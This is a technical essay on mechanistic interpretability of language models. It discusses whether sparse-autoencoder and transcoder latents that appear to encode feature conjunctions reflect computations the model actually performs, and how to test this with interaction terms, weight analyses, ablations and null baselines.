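Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests on language models would detect wrong directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with random decoder directions that were either kept close to their starting points or frozen. The table gives results for one layer and one SAE type. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity without altering the others.

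| Decoder directions | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of at least 0.8 with random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 with random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at random, matched to the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

A language model also wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent fired. The predictions were right 90% of the time for fully trained latents and 88% for those in the second row.

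Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. In their significance tests across layers and models, the trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though each comparison was based on only three runs. The baseline in the second row is also less random than it sounds. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, the remaining 36% of its squared length can lie in any other direction, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of the model. The stricter limit of 0.95 leaves 10% free, and the scores are lower but still well above chance.

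The descriptions matter most for conjunctions. In the second row the encoder trained freely, so a latent could learn to fire on a recognisable combination of properties while its decoder direction stayed mostly random. So a clear, accurate description of when a latent fires is evidence only about the encoder.

### Could the activations settle the matter?

One of Apollo Research's arguments against describing a layer's activations in isolation uses red and blue squares and circles. Four latents can represent either the two colours and two shapes or the four combinations, so both dictionaries are the same size. The combinations need only one active latent per object instead of two, so a sparse method will learn them. Changing the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the combinations are still the shorter description. One could build a method that looks for colour and shape separately, but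 Apollo Research calls this cheating, since the activations don't show whether later layers read them separately.

A commenter replied that a good method could detect, from the activations alone, that the space splits into two independent parts. Apollo Research agreed that this is possible in principle, but said the model does not necessarily use the structure in its activations. Both points seem right, because a researcher can measure an interaction term from the layer's activations alone but has to look at later layers to learn whether the model uses the combinations as units.

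Another commenter doubted that the choice matters much, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so their combined effect on later features equals the effect of "red". Apollo Research objected that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. The argument is reasonable for finding which concepts affect an output, but it fails for finding what the network computed, and it can mislead about new cases. If the training data contained no red triangles, a dictionary of combinations has no latent for one, but a model with a separate colour feature may still handle it easily.

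Apollo Research claimed in its title only that this kind of interpretability "may be doomed", and it accepted in the discussion that its examples are not conclusive. It also doesn't claim that SAEs always learn combinations, as its example with 81 pairs shows.

### Remedies and real conjunctions

A remedy should remove a latent for a + b but keep one for c. Discouraging all combinations would also hide the conjunctions that the model computes.

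**Allowing more active latents.** A TopK SAE gains nothing from a composite latent if k is at least the number of active features, because separate latents already reconstruct the activation exactly and using fewer would not lower the loss. Under an L1 penalty, there is always an incentive to merge features. This difference may partly explain why TopK did so well in the synthetic test, where k matched the average number of active features. A TopK SAE could still represent a real conjunction, since a, b and c could each have a latent. But nobody knows the right k for a language model, and if k is too small, merging becomes useful again. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had no clear advantage over their frozen versions either.

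Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosines between decoder directions. A composite (a + b)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with both a and b, so the penalty would discourage a dictionary that contains all three. In a quick trial by a commenter, with 8,192 latents, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, but the trial didn't test whether composites disappeared. In the toy study with two sets of features, two versions of the penalty made no difference, and could hardly have made one, because the diagonals of a square are just as perpendicular to each other as its axes are.

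The penalty's effect on real conjunctions depends on the direction of c. If c is perpendicular to a and b, the penalty helps, because it favours a latent for c alone over the merged a + b + c. In a layer of random Gaussian weights, however, the interaction term has a cosine of about −0.41 with the layer's response to either feature, so a penalty on absolute cosines would work against a real conjunction.

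A Matryoshka SAE, the type that scored 0.88 on the synthetic benchmark, trains nested dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. A small group has too few latents to list every combination, so it should learn general features such as "red" and "circle". These latents keep firing in the larger groups, where a latent for a + b would count both features twice. If the model adds a real interaction term c, the early latents leave it unexplained and a later latent can learn it.

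In principle, nesting removes false conjunctions and keeps real ones, provided that the early latents are clean. The benchmark supports only the claim that nesting removes false ones. It contains no interaction terms, so a method that could never learn a conjunction would not score lower for it. Testing whether nesting keeps real conjunctions would require synthetic data with a known set of interaction terms added to the sums.

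Apollo Research suggests including information about the model's computation, for example with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through sparse latents. A commenter noted that transcoders favour combinations of colour and shape for the same reason SAEs do, and Apollo Research agreed that standard transcoders don't solve the problem. It also suggests decomposing several layers at once with a penalty on the connections between their latents, though it doubts that any public technique in its basic form handles all of its examples. If later layers use colour and shape separately, a dictionary of combinations needs extra connections to reproduce this, so the penalty would favour separate latents. If a later layer responds only to red circles, a latent for the conjunction would save connections. The penalty would therefore preserve conjunctions that the model uses, but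 it could still discard ones that a layer computes and no later layer uses.

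## Testing whether the model computed the conjunction

If a model only adds "red" and "circle", its activations have no interaction term, even if a dictionary learner finds a "red circle" latent in them. A nonzero interaction term is therefore better evidence of a conjunction than such a latent. Measuring the term can also show where in the network the conjunction arises and how much of it a given latent contains.

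### Estimating the interaction term

Take one photograph and edit the object in it to make four versions: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. With A for red and B for circle, the interaction term defined earlier is

c = h(A, B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither).

In an additive layer, the rest of the photograph adds the same vector to all four activations, so that vector cancels. Averaging over many photographs removes effects specific to any one background.

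Natural text rarely comes in such matched sets, and without matching, the other features don't cancel. Suppose these features add a random vector of squared length 10 to each activation. One estimate of c combines four activations, so its noise has squared length 40, and averaging over 100 sets reduces this only to 0.4. A genuine c of length 0.5 has a squared length of 0.25, so noise alone would make an additive layer seem to have a larger interaction than this.

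Splitting the sets in half removes this bias. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the dot product of the averages from the two halves equals the squared length of c in expectation. In the example, this product would be near 0.25 for the genuine conjunction and near 0 for the additive layer, with a typical error of about 0.03 if the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons.

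*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in the closest published version of the test. It examines words such as "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs, and writes the mean activation for each word in each class as the sum of an overall mean, a word component, a class component and an interaction. For two features, each present or absent, this interaction is c/4 with alternating signs.

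In six language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction between word and class made up less than 1% of the word-and-class structure at the embedding layer, where a word's vector hardly depends on its class. At the deepest layer, it made up 10–24% when the classes were noun and verb, and 5–9% when they were subject and object. Houghton and colleagues then removed each word's mean and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. In the largest model of each family, a linear classifier still distinguished noun from verb uses of a single word with 90–94% accuracy. They attribute only a small part of the interaction to differences in context.

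These language models are therefore not purely additive, but that doesn't show that training built a feature for "walk as a verb". Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language with 60 words and four classes. When the language contained only separate word and class effects, the ReLU networks still had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median of 0.6% in the widest networks, and linear networks cannot produce one. An interaction above zero is therefore not enough to show that a network learned a conjunction.

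### Interactions that are not conjunctions

**Normalisation.** An earlier section showed that rescaling a + b to length 1 gives an interaction within the span of a and b. Real activations also contain a background vector n, which changes the result. If n, a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, rescaling each of the four activations to length 1 gives

c = 0.16n − 0.13(a + b).

About 44% of its squared length lies along n. A researcher who removed only a and b would mistake that remainder for a conjunction. The researcher also has to remove the background activation, separately for each matched set, because its direction differs between inputs. Attention causes a similar problem because its weights sum to 1. A head that attends fully to A or B when only one is present may output (a + b)/2 when both are.

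If neurons saturate, meaning their activations stop increasing at some level, removing the separate effects of A and B can leave a nonzero c even when the model has no feature for "A and B". Suppose A excites neurons 1 and 2, B excites neurons 2 and 3, and no neuron can exceed 1. The responses are (1, 1, 0) to A, (0, 1, 1) to B and (1, 1, 1) to both, so c is (0, −1, 0). One third of its squared length lies outside the span of the two separate responses. A feature for "A or B" has the same effect, because its direction appears in h(A), h(B) and h(A, B) but not in h(neither), so it enters c with a minus sign.

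The cosine between c and each separate response can help here. It is −0.71 in the saturation example and about −0.41 in a layer of random Gaussian weights, and it would be 0 if the AND had a separate perpendicular feature. But it is about −0.2 in the U-AND network that Newgas trained, so a moderately negative cosine doesn't rule out learning.

Correlated feature strengths can be mistaken for a conjunction. If red things are redder when they are circles, the activations for neither feature, red alone, circle alone and both might be 0, a, b and 1.3a + b. The last differs from a + b by 0.3a, which lies along a and is easy to discount. It is harder to discount if a stronger red also points in a slightly different direction. Matching feature strengths across the four inputs avoids both problems.

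A network with a feature for blue squares but none for red circles also gives a nonzero c, because h(neither), measured here on a blue square, has a plus sign. Testing several colours and shapes shows which feature is present, since a feature for red circles alone would add an extra vector only in the red-circle cell of the colour-by-shape grid.

The test can also miss real conjunctions. Other active inputs may already have pushed an AND gate above its threshold, where it only sums its inputs, so the test may detect the conjunction only when fewer inputs are active. If the model computes the conjunction only in some contexts, averaging over all contexts shrinks the measured effect. The effect may also be smaller than the noise, or appear at a different layer or token from the one tested.

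### Comparing activations before and after a layer

Measuring c on both sides of a layer shows where it arises. In a transformer, each layer adds its output F(h) to the activation h that it receives, so

c after the layer = c before the layer + the interaction term of F.

A jump at one layer doesn't prove that this layer combined A and B, because it may only have amplified an interaction that it received. To separate these cases, one can construct the activation that an additive model would have had, h* = h(A) + h(B) − h(neither), and run the layer on it. The quantity

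F(h*) − F(h(A)) − F(h(B)) + F(h(neither))

is what the layer creates from additive input. The remainder, F(h(A, B)) − F(h*), is its response to the interaction that was already there.

This calculation is an inference from the theory, and I know of no published test that uses it on conjunctive latents. It can give a false positive if h* is unlike anything the layer has received and the layer responds oddly to it, or if the layer normalises its input. It can give a false negative if several layers build the conjunction in small steps, none of which stands out. Houghton and colleagues measure the interaction at every layer and find that it grows with depth, but any stack of nonlinear layers that starts from a nearly additive embedding could show some growth. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the growth depends on training.

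### A real conjunction inside a partly composite latent

An earlier section described a latent that stores a + b + c. If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, only one third of the latent's squared length lies outside the span of a and b, so a researcher could dismiss it as composite and miss the conjunction.

The fraction outside the span is a poor test by itself because it depends on the length of c. When c has length 0.3, the fraction is 0.09/2.09, or about 4%, and training error can easily exceed that. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with a + b has 19% of its squared length in other directions, even if the model has no interaction term.

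The cases differ in the direction of what remains after removing a, b and the background from the latent. The remainder's cosine with a separately measured c should be near 1 if the latent stored a + b + c, but about as small as for two random directions if the latent is a merged a + b with random error.

The encoder needs its own check, because a latent's decoder can include c while its encoder ignores it. This check compares the encoder's output on the constructed activation h* with its output on the real red circle. Before the bias is added, an encoder with vector a + b gives 2 on both. An encoder with vector a + b + c gives 2 on h* and 3 on the real red circle, so its response falls when the interaction is missing. Both checks are inferences from the theory. Neither can identify the origin of c, since a dictionary learner would store a by-product of random weights as readily as a learned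 conjunction. They can also miss a real c that the dictionary has assigned to a different latent or left out.

The measured overlap depends on the reference used to calculate the effects. Houghton and colleagues find that 11–24% of the noun-verb interaction lies in the span of the word and class components, several times more than for random subspaces, and conclude that the model does not keep the three separate. Averaging could account for much of this overlap. Suppose "walk" has an extra, perpendicular component only when it is a verb. The word component for "walk" averages over both classes, so it contains half of that extra component. The expected overlap is then the interaction's share of the structure divided by the word component's share, or 11–37% in these models. Measuring each effect as a difference from a "neither" input avoids this problem because it does not average the conjunction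 into the separate effects.

### Neurons that respond only to the pair

The weights can show how a layer computes the conjunction. In both designed constructions, some neurons respond to A and B together but not to either one alone, and the theory predicts how many such neurons there should be.

| Layer | Neurons that respond only to the pair | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, 10,000 neurons | About 25 | Every pair |
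| Output channels, 14,000 neurons | 14 for inputs that feed only the same AND | Pairs on the list; unrelated inputs share 0.014 neurons on average |
| Untrained Gaussian weights, 10,000 neurons | None by themselves; about 146 when one other input is active | Every pair |
| Newgas's trained U-AND layer, in his illustration | None | None |

Surprisingly, the untrained layer has 146 such neurons, more than the layer built from AND gates. They arise when the third input pushes a neuron below its threshold and both A and B are needed to bring it back above. With three Gaussian weights, this happens in 1.5% of neurons on average. Simply counting these neurons would therefore find a footprint for any pair in an untrained layer.

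Repeating the measurement on many backgrounds removes these neurons. With zero bias and Gaussian weights, a neuron with input weights w₁ and w₂ qualifies only if both weights are positive and the background falls in a narrow range below zero. Even with the best possible weights, the background falls in that range only 16% of the time. In the random-subset layer, a neuron that contains both A and B qualifies on 95% of backgrounds with one other active input. Neurons that qualify on most backgrounds are therefore good evidence of AND gates rather than random mixing. This criterion is also an inference, and it assumes near-zero biases in the untrained layer.

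The absence of such neurons means little, because Newgas's layer computes its ANDs without them. Counting every neuron with an interaction term would detect that circuit, but it would also flag untrained layers, since about half of the neurons in a random Gaussian layer have an interaction term for any given pair.

The published weight tests check for shared connections instead. Adler and colleagues recovered the eight ANDs of their small networks by correlating columns of input weights. In a language model, one would instead take the dot product of each neuron's weights with a feature's direction. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose a version of this that factors each weight matrix into one matrix that decodes the incoming features and another that writes them onto new codes, but they have tried it only on small networks.

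Overlapping directions complicate this approach. If a and b have a cosine of 0.3, their effective weights will have a correlation of about 0.3 even when the underlying weights are random, so a test has to detect correlation beyond that. Shi and colleagues describe a one-layer language model in which the weights between related features and the accidental weights due to overlap are similar in size, so no cutoff separates them. A pattern across many neurons is safer evidence than one large weight.

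For trained language models, the closest result is an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but not to other word pairs containing one of its halves. The same neurons also responded to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three neurons separated one compound from the other observed combinations almost perfectly, as shared AND gates should. However, the experiment did not show that the layer had more features than neurons, and the neurons' inputs might already have contained the conjunction.

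### Layers that multiply

A bilinear layer makes the weight test much simpler. Each of its neurons takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them. If neuron k has input vectors gₖ and uₖ and output vector wₖ, the layer's interaction term for a and b is

c = Σ wₖ[(gₖ·a)(uₖ·b) + (gₖ·b)(uₖ·a)].

This is exact for every background, because products involving other features cancel in the four-way difference. One can therefore calculate c for any pair from the weights and the two directions, without running the model. In a ReLU layer, however, c depends on which other features are active.

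The calculation still needs a null level, which is higher for bilinear layers than for ReLU layers. With random Gaussian weights, the interaction in a bilinear layer's neuron outputs is √2 times as long as the response to *a* alone, compared with 0.6 times in a random ReLU layer. It is therefore normal for an untrained bilinear layer to have an interaction longer than either separate response.

Many current language models use gated layers, in which one weighted sum passes through a smooth threshold before being multiplied by another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that such a neuron is approximately bilinear when its output is large. If the gate's sum detects "red" and the other sum detects "circle", their product is an AND in a single neuron. The formula above is a reasonable approximation for strong activations, but it fails near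 the threshold, where the gate suppresses negative values. It also requires the directions a and b, and an error in either carries over to c.

### Transcoders

Each transcoder latent has one direction for reading from a layer's input and another for writing to the layer's output. For a suspected conjunction, one can compare the latent's output direction with the interaction term that the layer creates. An SAE does not allow this comparison because it is trained on only one set of activations.

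Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared a transcoder with an SAE on a model whose computational units are known. They trained a small language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each ReLU layer, of which only the eight strongest could be active at a time. They gave the SAE and the transcoder the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The cosine between a neuron's true output vector and the closest latent averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. These cosines correspond to about half of the true vector's squared length for the transcoder and a fifth for the SAE. The setting favours the transcoder because the layer it imitates has the same form. The match could be worse in an ordinary layer that spreads each conjunction over many shared neurons.

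Training rewards a transcoder for merging features, just as it does an SAE, so a transcoder can also compute an AND that the layer does not. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, citing Olah, warns more generally that a transcoder can predict a layer's output through memorised shortcuts instead of the layer's own mechanism.

Detecting a pair of adjacent words requires an AND, so such pairs are a natural test case. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them. For 76% of the pairs, the input that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the pair, whereas almost no single neuron passed this check. Selected neurons still separated the pairs from other text with an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, so a high detection score did not mean that a neuron was specific to the pair. The latents might represent conjunctions that many neurons compute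 together, read conjunctions already present in the layer's input, or reflect conjunctions computed by the transcoder itself. Running the layer on an additive input would help distinguish these possibilities.

Another comparison uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output changes with small changes in its input. If the layer computes A AND B, a small increase in B changes the output only when A is present, so the Jacobian depends on A. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared whole Jacobians rather than this dependence, and found that transcoder latents matched the layer's Jacobian well mainly when the latents were close copies of single neurons. A latent for a word pair can therefore reproduce the layer's output without reproducing its computation.

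Two related methods look for interactions between latents, but neither isolates conjunctions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses crosscoders, which are dictionaries that describe several layers with one set of latents, and scores a pair of latents by how strongly both feed the same neuron. A neuron well above its threshold adds its inputs, so the score can be high even when c is zero. The score also depends on the dictionary. Adding a training penalty on these interactions raised the strongest latent's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Merging a and b into one latent could produce some of that increase.

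*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) used products of pairs of latents to predict an SAE's reconstruction error in a three-billion-parameter language model. The full correction, which also had linear terms, reduced the error by 23%, but the products supplied only 4.5% of that correction. Even this small part could be an artifact, because a TopK encoder keeps only its k strongest latents, which makes its errors depend on combinations of features even when the layer is additive. Claflin also altered one latent of a second SAE, trained on the correction, and found an interaction between formality and emotion in the model's outputs (p = 0.027). The interaction was about as significant with that latent set to zero, so it can't be attributed to the latent.

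### Whether the latent survives a new dictionary

Whether a model computes a conjunction should not depend on how a researcher trains the dictionary. One test is to retrain the dictionary with a different random seed, size, sparsity penalty or dataset and check whether the latent returns. The result is limited evidence, because a composite latent can be a stable optimum of the training objective and so return even if the model does not compute the conjunction.

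Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then counted the latents in one that closely matched a latent in the other. As the transcoders grew from 32,000 to a million latents, the number of matched latents rose from about 9,800 to 22,000, but their share fell from 30% to 2%. In the smallest transcoder, 78% of the matched latents were close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only such copies correspond stably to something in the layer. However, about half of the matched latents in the largest transcoder did not meet their criterion for a copy.

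A conjunction in superposition is spread across several neurons, so its direction doesn't closely match that of any one of them. If 25 neurons contribute equally and write in perpendicular directions, the result has a cosine of 0.2 with each. The conjunction therefore belongs to the group of latents that varies most between seeds, and failing this test of stability across seeds is only weak evidence that the model didn't compute it. Passing is also weak evidence that the model did, because the SAEs in the toy study of composed features repeatedly found the merged directions.

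Larger dictionaries have room for more composites and more real conjunctions, so a new latent could be either. A latent for c alone, separate from a and b, is more useful evidence of a real conjunction, because an additive layer gives the dictionary no reason to learn one. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bushnaq and colleagues that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. The number of components in use stayed near 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the dictionary. The stable count is encouraging, but nobody has used this method to tell real conjunctions from composites.

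By the earlier argument about TopK dictionaries, raising k, the number of active latents, should break up a composite but keep a latent for the conjunction c if the model computed it. Synthetic tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which Shi and colleagues review, support the first half of this prediction. Dictionaries with too few active latents mixed correlated features, but those with too many learned other kinds of mixture, so a real conjunction may also disappear at high k.

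Another test is to remove inputs that contain both A and B from the dictionary's training data. This leaves the model, and any c it computes, unchanged, but every latent that fires only on the pair then reduces the dictionary's total loss by less, whether or not c exists. By the earlier calculation for an L1 penalty weight of 0.1, a latent for a perpendicular c of length 1 reduces the loss 16 times as much per joint occurrence as a composite in an additive layer, so it should survive at a co-occurrence rate up to 16 times lower. At length 0.3, its reduction is barely larger than the composite's (0.063 against 0.056), and the test can't distinguish the two. Researchers have varied co-occurrence in synthetic data, but resampling the data for a real model's dictionary in this way is a proposal based on the theory.

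### Setting the null level

Each of these measurements needs to be compared with the same measurement on untrained weights and on pairs of features whose conjunction has no use, as proposed earlier for probes. Re-randomising only the layer under study is a more precise control than using an untrained copy of the whole model, because the layer still receives the trained features. Shuffling the layer's weights instead of redrawing them also preserves their sizes.

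Shi and colleagues review an example from chess, where the right to castle is a conjunction because neither the king nor the rook can have moved. Probes for castling rights scored 0.89 on a randomly initialised transformer, because those rights correlate with the move number and other surface features of the transcript. If only the trained model had been probed, a similar score would have looked like evidence that it had learned the conjunction.

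To compare the candidate with arbitrary pairs, a researcher might measure c for a few hundred pairs matched to it in frequency, length and overlap, and check whether the candidate's c is higher than nearly all of theirs. This controls for saturation and for by-products of training, which an untrained copy of the model does not have. The random subspaces and shuffled labels in the study of nouns and verbs control for chance and noise, but not for by-products of training.

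Both comparisons can be too strict. If training improves every conjunction a little, as it does in a network trained on U-AND, the candidate will not stand out from other pairs. Hänni and colleagues suggest that later layers could learn to use a by-product that was there from the start. That by-product may be no larger than in an untrained copy, so only its use by later layers would distinguish it.

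The table gives the expected results when noise is low and c is not too short. "Published" means that someone has run the test or a very similar one, not that anyone has validated it for conjunctive latents.

| Test | Composite latent in an additive layer | By-product of random weights | Learned conjunction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction term outside the separate effects and background | Zero | Present | Present | Published for words and classes |
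| Size of that term compared with arbitrary pairs | No larger | About the same | Larger, unless training favours all pairs | Inference |
| Size compared with a re-randomised layer | Smaller | About the same | Usually larger | Inference |
| Interaction from a constructed additive input | None | Present at the layer | Present at the layer that computes it | Inference |
| Remainder of the latent after removing a and b | Random error | Along c, if the latent stores it | Along c, if the latent stores it | Inference |
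| Neurons that respond only to the pair on most backgrounds | None | None | Present for AND gates, absent in dense circuits | Inference; related result for compound words |
| Shared input weights beyond the overlap of a and b | None | None | Present if the task singles out the pair | Published in small networks |
| New dictionary seed | Often returns | May return | May return | Published for transcoders |
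| TopK dictionary with larger k | Splits into a and b | A latent for c can remain | A latent for c can remain | Partly published, on synthetic data |
| Fewer joint occurrences in the dictionary's data | Disappears early | Lasts longer if c is long | Lasts longer if c is long | Inference; co-occurrence varied in synthetic data |

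## Testing whether the model uses the conjunction

A layer can compute "red AND circle" without any later layer reading the result. Even a random layer produces an interaction term for every pair of its inputs, and a trained network may read only a few of them. Shi and colleagues point out that showing a model relies on a readable conjunction requires evidence about its later computation. A researcher can get that evidence by changing the interaction term c and measuring the effect on the output.

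### Removing c and adding it

Subtracting c from the activation for a red circle, while leaving a and b in place, tests whether later layers depend on c. The subtraction should remove only the part of c outside the span of a, b and the background. The rest of c can come from normalisation, and removing it would also change how strongly the activation represents red or round. The reverse test adds c, at its natural strength, to the activation for a red square or a blue circle.

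Suppose that a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and that a dictionary learner has stored a + b + c as one latent. A neuron in a later layer could detect red circles in at least three ways:

- from a and b, with ReLU(h·a + h·b − 1)
- from c alone, with ReLU(h·c)
- from all three, with ReLU(h·a + h·b + h·c − 2)

| Activation | Reads a and b | Reads c | Reads all three |
|---|---|---|---|
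| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, whole latent removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle, c removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle, c added | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle, moved a distance of 1 along a + b | 1.41 | 0 | 0.41 |

Removing c alone tests whether the model uses it, because this silences only the neurons that read c. Removing the whole latent silences all three neurons, so it cannot show whether the model uses c. The neuron that reads a and b would go silent even in a purely additive layer, where the latent stores a + b and c does not exist.

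In a whole network, the answer may be a proportion. Let Y be an output such as the score for the caption "red circle". Its own interaction is

Y(both) − Y(red only) − Y(circle only) + Y(neither).

If this is 4 normally and falls to 1 when we remove c from the red-circle activation, three quarters of the effect depends on c. Later layers compute the remaining quarter from a and b. An output that responds specifically to red circles is therefore not evidence that the model uses c from an earlier layer.

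| Removing c | Adding c | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the response | Produces the response | Later layers use c, and c is enough |
| Weakens the response | No effect | Later layers use c together with a and b |
| No effect | Produces the response | Later layers can respond to c but have another route on real inputs |
| No effect | No effect | c is idle for this output |

When removal has no effect, it helps to measure the interaction term again in later layers. If the term has returned to its usual size, the model has rebuilt the conjunction from a and b or kept a copy elsewhere. A null result also applies only to the output and inputs tested, so tests on a language model should compare the full distribution over next words in many contexts.

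### Choosing the comparison directions

Any change to an activation may disturb the output, so each test needs a comparison with changes of the same length in other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 small responded much less to changes in uniformly random directions than to changes in random directions based on the mean and covariance of real activations. Almost any candidate would therefore appear to have an unusually large effect when compared with uniformly random directions. The interaction terms of arbitrary pairs of features are a stricter control.

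A change along a + b controls for a different error. An estimate of c is never exact, so adding it may also add some redness and roundness. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with a + b, and a change of the same length along a + b has ten times the effect of adding the estimate, the estimate's component along a + b could account for the whole result.

Removing c also shifts the read-off of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) bounds these side effects for interventions on latents, and the bound shrinks as the decoder directions get closer to perpendicular. Conjunctions that share an input are likely to overlap more than unrelated ones, so a researcher should check that the effect of removing "red AND circle" does not come from weakening "red AND large".

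### Small changes and error correction

If later layers clean up interference, a small change to c may have no effect even though the model uses c. With Adler and Shavit's thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4, for example, removing 20% of c would change nothing, while removing 80% would have the same effect as removing all of it. If later layers read c linearly, the effect would be proportional to the amount removed. Tests should therefore remove c in steps, up to and including complete removal.

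Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this pattern in whole activations rather than in a single conjunction. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token texts and rotated an early activation at the last token towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The model's next-word probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, the probabilities changed immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

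Error correction could explain the plateau because a random rotation spreads its effect thinly over many features. Heimersheim and Mendel roughly guess that about 100 of 20,000 features are active at once. If the active features are perpendicular and equally strong, a 40° rotation in 768 dimensions lowers each of them from 1 to 0.77 and adds a typical error of 0.23 to the inactive ones. These values are just inside the thresholds of 3/4 and 1/4. However, the largest of 20,000 errors would be about four times the typical one, so some inactive features would pass the lower threshold already at 10°. A 40° plateau therefore fits this mechanism only if a few false features hardly affect the output.

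Under the same assumptions, removing one feature rotates the activation by about 6°. A random rotation of that size has almost no effect in GPT-2 small, so a clear effect from removing c would be hard to attribute to disturbing the activation in general.

### Other explanations for plateaus

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model without superposition should give similar results if it represents features linearly and behaves correctly. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the one in the theory of computation in superposition.

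The post had also reported that GPT-2 small responded sooner to a change towards another real activation than towards a random one, as expected if real activations differ in relatively few features. Lee (2024) found that this comparison was flawed because computing the perturbation directions had involved subtracting the original activation, and Heimersheim then became less confident in the result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used a better baseline and found that SAE reconstruction errors no longer had an abnormally large effect on the model's predictions.

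Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) later located the plateaus more precisely in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*. They took pairs of texts that differ only in their last token and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became sharper with each layer. They vanished when the researchers froze the outputs of the feedforward layers, but freezing attention made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave nearly the same curves.

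These results place the plateaus in the layers that could correct errors, but they don't show that those layers do correct them. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) rules out one simple alternative, that each plateau is a single linear piece of the network. A network of ReLU neurons is exactly linear wherever no neuron switches on or off, but the stable regions appear to be much larger than these linear pieces, so the flat response must hold across many switches.

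In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) traced paths between pairs of activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much several layers stretched each part of the path. Paths between two real activations crossed a strongly stretched barrier, while synthetic activations generally shared one region. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. Later layers gradually moved synthetic activations towards the behaviour of real ones.

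Such layers might pull an activation back towards a familiar overall pattern without correcting individual features, which could undo a small change to c. The tests could also overstate c's effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from SAE latents lacked plateaus like those around real activations. An activation with c removed is also synthetic, so the model may be unusually sensitive there. Random changes of equal size at the same point would test for this.

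### Whether later layers favour particular directions

The theory also predicts that later layers respond more readily to a change along one feature than to the same amount of change split between two. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took candidate features from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and altered an early layer until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

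Let u and v be the amounts of change along two directions, each measured in units of the amount that crosses the threshold by itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the mixtures that just reach the threshold with

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, an equal mixture needs the same total length as a single direction in these units. For larger p, the mixture must be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the extra length calculated from the mean of p.

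| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra length for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen to maximise the response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The preference for single candidate features is small, but for matched prompts it appeared in all six models. It faded as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidates. In a toy network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the true directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The low values in language models may therefore reflect inaccurate directions.

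A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for the highest p found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that the plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region where real activations lie.

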